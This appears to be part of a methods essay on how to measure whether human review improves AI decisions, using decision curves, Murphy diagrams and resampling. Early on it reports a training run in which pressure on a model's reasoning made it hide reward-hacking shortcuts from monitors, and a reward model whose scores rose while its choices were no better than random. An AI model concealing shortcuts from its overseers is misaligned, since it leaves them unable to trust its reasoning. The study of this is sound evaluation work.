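People may not notice when someone changes their recorded approval. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' preferences between pieces of text, and they did not notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model, which predicts what people will approve of. Choosing responses with this model was no better than choosing at random, yet the scores it gave kept rising.

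A simple check on whether approval measures correctness is how often reviewers agree. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement rates in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers. Strong disagreement would show that approval is a poor measure of correctness, though agreement would not prove the reviewers right, since a persuasive wrong answer can convince all of them.

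### Bugs found and false bugs

Code review offers the clearest example of comparing an AI with and without a person on two metrics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models to point out problems in code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the benefit of adding a person appears mainly when the metric counts false reports. Coding models have improved enormously since then, so the result tells us more about the metrics than about current AI.

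False alarms can be counted accurately only if every real error is known. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) ran into this problem with AI judges that looked for errors in answers based on source documents. The researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer, and initially counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided that claim. People then reviewed 25 of these flags and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, two cases came from labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. Because the sample was so small, the true share of false alarms among such flags could still be as high as about 12%.

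An evaluation of human reviewers can count correct reports as errors. If an evaluator plants ten bugs in AI-written code and treats every other report as false, any other real bug a reviewer finds counts as a false alarm, so the most careful reviewer may get the worst false-alarm rate.

The choice of reference labels also mattered in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), which trained a small model to choose carers to contact about home-care work. The small model did not seem to approve too many carers when judged against the labels of the larger model that taught it. When judged against a professional scheduler's labels, it had a higher false-approval rate than the system in use (0.273 versus 0.199) but a lower false-rejection rate (0.024 versus 0.098). This trade-off appeared only with the scheduler's labels, and another scheduler might have applied a different standard.

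### Fewer flags and more hidden shortcuts

Safety teams often count how many problems a reviewer or monitoring system flags. The count falls if the AI causes fewer problems, but also if its problems become harder to detect.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. In a small training run not used for any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

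If the 26% increase reflects the number of actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of about 10%. The vocabulary count fell by more than that, even though the total number of shortcuts rose.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them.

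No human reviewer took part in this run, so it is evidence about the signals a reviewer would see, not about how people respond to them. A reviewer who judged the model by its reasoning would have reported steady improvement, even though its solutions contained more shortcuts than before.

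## How to report results so that the verdict can be checked

Readers can check a verdict on human oversight only if they can work it out again with a different error metric, comparator or base rate. Many studies leave out a number that readers would need, often the AI's result without a reviewer. An evaluator can avoid such gaps by working in this order:

1. Name the decision that depends on the results, and who bears the cost of each kind of error.
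2. Choose a primary loss function before seeing any results.
3. Report every comparator: the machine alone, the person alone, and the two together.
4. Publish the raw counts or, for forecasts, each pair of errors.
5. Show the range of losses over which the verdict holds.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole products, reviewers or cases.

### Choices to make before seeing the results

Which outcome to measure depends on the decision the results will inform. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested an AI that helps people mark arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. The human-AI teams typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual arousals. But they often beat the AI alone on clinically important arousal counts when they used a transparent AI and checked its output. A missed arousal and a false one cancel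 out in a count, so a clinic that diagnoses from counts may have good reason to keep the human reviewer.

Errors often harm people other than those who make them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which AI help raised dentists' average sensitivity in detecting tooth decay from 72% to 81%, with no significant change in specificity. The dentists also chose invasive treatment more often. An evaluator who counted only the extra decay found would leave out this burden on patients.

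Once it is clear how bad each kind of error is, the evaluator can express this as a loss function. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, agree with the economist Patton that people who ask for forecasts should name the one loss function they will use to judge them. Evaluators who don't choose a loss function tend to use a familiar metric instead. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, which is the right metric only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

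The written plan should also specify how to treat months with zero demand. In the manufacturer's records that Davydenko and Fildes studied, 271 of the 6,882 forecasts were for such months. MAPE leaves these forecasts out, even though everything forecast for those months was surplus.

The planner and whoever sets up the software both need to know the chosen metric. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* criticizes studies that compare methods by MAE when the researchers' own method was trained to minimize absolute error and its rivals to minimize squared error.

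### Comparators that are expensive to run

An organization that uses an AI with a reviewer sees only what the two achieve together. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue that the organization should keep this arrangement only if the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians without it and lower than the AI alone. In one of the melanoma settings, AI support raised clinicians' scores by 0.084, but they were still 0.021 below the AI's.

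Those scores come from the Brier score alone, which squares the gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score averages the loss from decisions over every threshold from 0 to 1, with equal weight. At half of those thresholds, a false alarm counts as worse than a miss, and few doctors would agree with that. The six results are strong evidence that the comparator matters, but a hospital that worries mainly about missed melanomas should repeat the comparison with its own loss function.

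Running the missing comparator, whether the person alone or the AI alone, on every task may cost too much. Khosravi and Huo propose running it on a random sample instead. The evaluator first predicts how each comparator would have done on every task, then uses the sampled tasks to correct the predictions. If a task had a one-in-five chance of selection, its correction counts five times, to stand in for similar tasks that nobody repeated. Poor predictions widen the confidence interval but do not bias the estimate. An AI can usually redo a task cheaply, so most of the budget can go to people working without it.

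### Counts that show what the reviewer changed

Totals for each arrangement are not enough to calculate the uncertainty in the reviewer's effect. In the 1,000-case example from the courts section, the AI alone misses 20 of 50 harmful cases and the AI with a reviewer misses 10. The reviewer might have caught 12 of the AI's misses and wrongly cleared 2 cases that the AI had flagged, or caught all 20 misses and wrongly cleared 10 cases. Either way, the net reduction is 10 misses, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 17 in the first scenario and 0 to 20 in the second.

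An evaluator should therefore report how many AI errors the reviewer corrected and how many errors the reviewer introduced, separately for harmful and harmless cases. Readers can use these four counts and the totals to calculate any of the metrics for yes-or-no decisions discussed so far.

For forecasts, the equivalent is a file with the product, month, system forecast, final forecast and demand in each row. A company that wants to keep its sales secret can multiply all the quantities by one undisclosed number, which doesn't change MAPE, MASE, AvgRelMAE or the percentage change in MAE.

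### Decision curves for yes-or-no decisions

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to compare decisions across many possible judgments of how bad each kind of error is. The method starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest probability of harm at which someone would want to act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Nine of the 10 biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a threshold of t means that failing to act when needed is (1 − t)/t times as bad as acting unnecessarily.

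Net benefit subtracts the false alarms from the harmful cases caught, after converting them at this rate:

net benefit = (harmful cases caught)/n − (false alarms)/n × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of cases. In the 1,000-case example, the AI alone catches 30 harmful cases and raises 40 false alarms. With the reviewer, the figures are 40 and 90. The break-even cost ratio of 5 corresponds to a threshold of 1/6, at which t/(1 − t) is 1/5:

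AI alone: 0.030 − 0.040/5 = 0.022

AI with reviewer: 0.040 − 0.090/5 = 0.022

Either arrangement is then worth as much as catching 22 harmful cases in every 1,000 without a single false alarm.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It normally includes two simple alternatives, acting on every case and acting on none.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Flag nothing | AI alone | AI with reviewer | Flag everything |
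|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.050 | −0.900 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 | −0.140 |
| 1/20 | 19 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.040 |

Flagging nothing is best when a miss is less than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The AI alone is best from 1.3 to 5 times, the AI with a reviewer from 5 to 86 times, and flagging everything above 86 times. A reader given only the break-even ratio would not know that the reviewer's range has an upper limit.

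The table holds the AI's flags fixed. If the AI's threshold can change with the cost ratio, then under the normal distributions from the section on safety evaluations, the AI alone would reach a net benefit of 0.034 at a ratio of 19, which removes about four-fifths of the reviewer's lead. Above a ratio of about 27, the AI alone would outperform the reviewer, unless the reviewer also became more cautious.

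Decision curves are especially useful when a study reports all the comparators. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, published in 2025, tested an AI that looks for a dangerous folding of the bowel on children's X-rays. The AI alone had a sensitivity and a specificity of 81.7%. Three radiologists averaged 49.7% and 77.1% without the AI, and 47.6% and 93% with it. If 100 of every 1,000 children X-rayed had the condition, these rates would give the following results:

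| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 50 | 206 |
| Radiologists with AI | 52 | 63 |
| AI alone | 18 | 165 |

Giving radiologists the AI was worthwhile if a miss is less than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm. But the AI alone did better than radiologists with AI if a miss is more than about three times as bad, and many doctors would think it is. There were only three radiologists, so the result may reflect them more than radiologists in general.

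An evaluation should use the base rate found in real use. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, also from 2025, warns that the net benefit it reports is too high because 33.8% of the people in its sample had sepsis, compared with 5–15% in emergency departments. An evaluator can correct for a mismatch by applying the measured miss and false-alarm rates to a realistic mix of cases. If only 1 case in 1,000 is harmful in our example, neither arrangement is better than flagging nothing unless a miss is at least as bad as about 70 false alarms.

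Researchers also need to limit the range of thresholds they interpret. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 for referring a cell sample to an expert, but set 0.05 to 0.30 in advance as the range to interpret, which corresponds to cost ratios from 19 down to 2.3. For thresholds from 5% to 30%, *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) also reports the consequences per 1,000 patients, which are easier to picture than a net benefit.

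### When a miss is worse for some people than for others

A single decision curve can favour the wrong option if the same error does more harm in one group than in another. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size and the same threshold. Using a model to decide whom to treat, instead of treating everyone, lowers net benefit by 0.0173 in the first group and raises it by 0.0227 in the second, so the average favours the model.

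But treating a sick person adds 60 points of quality of life in the first group and only 45 in the second. The model therefore lowers quality of life by 1.04 points per person in the first group and raises it by 1.02 in the second, so treating everyone is slightly better.

Wang and colleagues suggest calculating how unequal the stakes must be to reverse the verdict. When the groups are the same size, this "K-value" is the gain in one group divided by the loss in the other, here 0.0227/0.0173, or about 1.31. The actual ratio of the stakes is 60/45, or 1.33, which is just enough to reverse the verdict. An evaluator can use the same calculation for a reviewer who catches more minor failures but fewer severe ones. If review helps in every group, unequal stakes cannot reverse the verdict.

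### Murphy diagrams for forecasts

The cost of a forecast error can depend on the level of demand as well as the size of the error. Ehm and colleagues designed the Murphy diagram to compare forecasts under a family of loss functions. It uses elementary scores, each of which measures how well a forecast guides one yes-or-no decision.

Suppose a company hires an extra van whenever forecast demand exceeds θ units. For forecasts of the median, the elementary score is 1 if the forecast leads to the wrong decision, which happens when θ lies between the forecast and actual demand, and 0 otherwise. (Ehm and colleagues use 1/2 instead of 1, which doesn't affect comparisons.) The diagram plots the average score for every value of θ.

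In the two-month example from the start, demand was 100 and then 10. The system forecast 60 and 12, and the planner changed these to 90 and 20.

| Threshold θ | Wrong decisions, system forecast | Wrong decisions, final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 to 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 to 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Any other value | 0 | 0 |

The planner's adjustments help a company if its threshold for needing the extra van is 60 to 90 units, harm it if the threshold is 12 to 20, and make no difference at any other threshold.

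Every loss function for which the median is the best forecast is a weighted sum of these elementary scores. MAE gives every threshold equal weight, so the area under each curve is the MAE, which is 21 for the system and 10 for the planner. If each threshold θ is weighted by 1/θ instead, low thresholds count more and the sum is the absolute difference between the logarithms of forecast and demand. The system does better on that metric, averaging 0.35 against the planner's 0.40. The median is the best forecast under both metrics, so a company that asks for the median still hasn't determined which forecast is better.

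If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good under every loss function in the family. The curves for the median can change only at a forecast or an outcome, so an evaluator needs to check only those thresholds. In this example, checking 10, 12, 20, 60, 90 and 100 is enough.

For forecasts of the mean, the loss from a wrong decision is the distance between θ and actual demand, as when someone invests θ and gets back a different amount. The area under the curve is then half the mean squared error. The check also has to include the values just below each forecast, because these curves can jump there.

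MAPE belongs to neither family. In the earlier example, demand is equally likely to be 50 or 200, and a planner raises every forecast from 100 to 150. The median curves for the two forecasts are identical, yet the change raises MAPE by 37.5 percentage points. A company that uses MAPE therefore cannot rely on a Murphy diagram for the median to predict whether a planner's adjustments will improve it.

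Ehm and colleagues used the method to compare professional forecasters with a statistical model that predicted US recessions. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower score at every threshold, and the difference was statistically clear at low thresholds, where a missed recession matters most. The professionals did better partly because they had recent information that the model lacked. In another comparison, the curves for two surveys of expected inflation crossed, but the confidence bands for the difference included zero everywhere, so the crossing could be due to chance.

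For yes-or-no decisions, a Murphy diagram contains the same information as a decision curve. Flores and colleagues plot the average loss at each threshold t, counting a false alarm as t and a miss as 1 − t, and show that net benefit equals the base rate minus this loss divided by 1 − t. Both displays therefore rank the arrangements in the same order at any threshold.

### Specification curves for the choices behind an analysis

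Some choices, such as whether to trim extreme values or which products to include, are not about costs. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, developed a way to show how much such choices affect the results. The researcher lists the reasonable ways to do the analysis, runs them all, and presents the estimates in order alongside the choices behind each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026).

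The manufacturer's results for all adjustments make a small specification curve:

| Metric | Change in error | Divides each error by | Average | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | +19% | that month's demand | arithmetic mean | no |
| MAPE | +8% | that month's demand | arithmetic mean | yes |
| MAD/Mean | +3% | product's average demand | arithmetic mean | no |
| MAD/Mean | −6% | product's average demand | arithmetic mean | yes |
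| MASE | −6% | naive forecast's MAE | arithmetic mean | no |
| AvgRelMAE | −10% | system forecast's MAE | geometric mean | no |
| AvgRelMAE | −11% | system forecast's MAE | geometric mean | yes |
| GMRAE | −13% | system's error that month | geometric mean | yes |
| GMRAE | −14% | system's error that month | geometric mean | no |
| MdAPE | −20% | that month's demand | median | no |

Every median or geometric mean shows a gain, while three of the five arithmetic means show harm. The kind of average matters more here than the scaling, since MAPE and MdAPE divide by the same number but their results fall at opposite ends of the range.

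The table's seven-to-three count in favour of oversight does not measure the strength of the evidence, because several rows are nearly the same metric and adding more percentage metrics would change the count without any new evidence. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes readers who focus on the estimates from those who focus on the choices that produced them. It argues that scholars tend to favour focusing on the choices, but that current displays do not support this well.

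Large analyses make this harder. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) covers 960 combinations of choices for one earlier study and needs six separate displays. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses AI to reanalyse published papers. Beneath each curve, it marks only the three kinds of choice that most often overturned the published result. An evaluator of human oversight could do the same and put the full list of choices in an appendix.

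### Uncertainty when errors come in groups

When ten reviewers each judge 100 cases, the 1,000 judgments are not independent, because a careless reviewer makes many of the errors. If the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer is 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large as for independent judgments. The study is then about as informative as 92 independent judgments, and the standard error of an 80% success rate is 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.3.

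Resampling can account for this. The evaluator draws ten reviewers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each reviewer's judgments. The evaluator recalculates the result for thousands of these samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. If the conclusion should also apply to new cases, the evaluator has to resample cases too. With only a few reviewers, the interval is still likely to be too narrow.

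In company records, the equivalent is to resample whole products, each with all its months. Because promotions can affect several products at once, the evaluator can also resample whole months and report the wider of the two intervals. When the same forecasts or cases appear under both arrangements, each resample should keep them paired.

An organization can sometimes act on a result even when the interval is wide. Vickers and colleagues compare the decision to choosing between two bus routes home. If one took 30 minutes on average and the other 35, it makes sense to take the first even if the difference is not statistically significant. That argument works when switching takes little effort and a mistake is easy to reverse. Dismissing all the reviewers is harder to undo, so an organization should ask for stronger evidence before doing so.

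### A model table and a verdict

The table below adds invented working hours and invented results for a person working alone to the 1,000-case example. Net benefit is multiplied by 1,000, so its unit is harmful cases caught.

| Per 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful | AI alone | Person alone | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 120 | 90 |
| Hours of staff time | 0 | 80 | 50 |
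| Net benefit if a miss equals 2 false alarms | 10 | −28 | −5 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 5 false alarms | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 20 false alarms | 28 | 26 | 35.5 |
| Cost ratio above which the reviewed AI is better (95% interval) | 5 (2.6 to 16) | any | – |

Below the table, the evaluator should list the reviewer's changes. Here, the reviewer caught 12 of the AI's misses, wrongly cleared 2 harmful cases, removed 15 false alarms and added 65 new ones.

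Those changes also determine the interval for k, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The reviewer's benefit is equivalent to avoiding 10k − 50 false alarms, with a standard error of √(12k² + 77). When k is between 2.6 and 16, the benefit is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the data do not clearly favour either arrangement. This calculation covers one reviewer and treats the cases as independent.

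The verdict could then read:

> Per 1,000 cases, the AI with a reviewer missed 10 fewer harmful cases and raised 50 more false alarms than the AI alone. We estimate that review is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5 times as bad as a false alarm. The evidence is clear only for ratios above 16, where review is better, and below 2.6, where the AI alone is better. These figures assume that 5% of cases are harmful and do not include the cost of staff time.

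"Human review improves safety" and "human review reduces accuracy" would both be poor summaries of the same results. An evaluator can leave out the relative weight of the two kinds of error only if one arrangement makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, as the reviewed AI does here compared with the person alone.

To include staff time in the net benefit, an evaluator can ask, as Vickers and colleagues suggest, how many cases people would be willing to check to find one harmful case if the check were perfect. If the answer is 500, the evaluator subtracts 1/500 from the reviewer's net benefit, and the break-even ratio rises from 5 to 6.25. If the answer is 100, the reviewer is never worthwhile, because they find only one extra harmful case for every 100 checked.

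*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) shows that even a small penalty for using human time can sharply reduce human involvement. Its policy chooses between a radiologist, an AI and both for each of 65 chest X-rays. With no penalty, the policy involved a radiologist in 94% of the decisions about one type of lung abnormality. A penalty of 0.02 on its performance score reduced this to 54%, and a penalty of 0.05 reduced it to 8%. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends reporting reliability, the burden of oversight and operating cost for the whole human-AI arrangement, instead of certifying the AI in isolation.

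### Objections to the procedure

Reporting several metrics gives an evaluator more chances to find a flattering one. If oversight had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The risk is usually smaller for metrics calculated from the same errors, because they are not independent, but it is still a reason to name one primary loss function in advance. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) offers a statistical correction for researchers who want to test many combinations. No correction is necessary for a claim that oversight helps under every metric listed, because one failure would refute it.

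The procedure largely resolves this objection for new studies. It helps less with old company records, because an analyst may already know which metric favours the planners. For those records, the best protection is to publish the paired errors.

Managers may need a single number. Davydenko and Fildes cite disagreement over metrics as an apparent reason why few companies track their overall forecast accuracy, so a complicated report could do more harm than a crude one. The break-even cost ratio is a single number that managers can compare with their company's own costs. Another option is to average the cost of errors over plausible thresholds only, as Flores and colleagues do. One of their breast cancer models had the worst Brier score over all thresholds (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest average cost between 1.66% and 3%, the range in which guidelines recommend preventive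 treatment.

The verdict can still depend on the range of thresholds. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer lowers the average cost from 0.0225 to 0.020 for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, but raises it from 0.0255 to 0.032 for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.50, the range that *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) uses for opioid misuse. A single score is therefore useful for routine monitoring if someone has justified the range in advance.

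When people disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, a curve can show whether the disagreement changes which option they should prefer. If a hospital considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms and patients' representatives say 50, both should prefer the reviewed AI in the table. If the hospital says 2, the two sides should prefer different options because their values differ, and more data on the same reviewers will not resolve that. Somebody with the authority to weigh both sides' interests has to decide. The curves also cannot settle which events count as harm, which was the deeper disagreement in child welfare.

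The procedure doesn't work well for disasters too rare to appear in the data. If none occurs in 1,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. But if a miss is normally as bad as 2 false alarms and a disaster is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, preventing three disasters in a million cases would make up for the false alarms that the reviewer in the table adds.

No affordable trial could measure an effect that small. The evaluator can still report how many disasters review would have to prevent to be worthwhile, and can estimate how often reviewers would catch them by planting examples. The evaluator has to judge how often real disasters would occur, and the report should state that judgment as an assumption next to the verdict.
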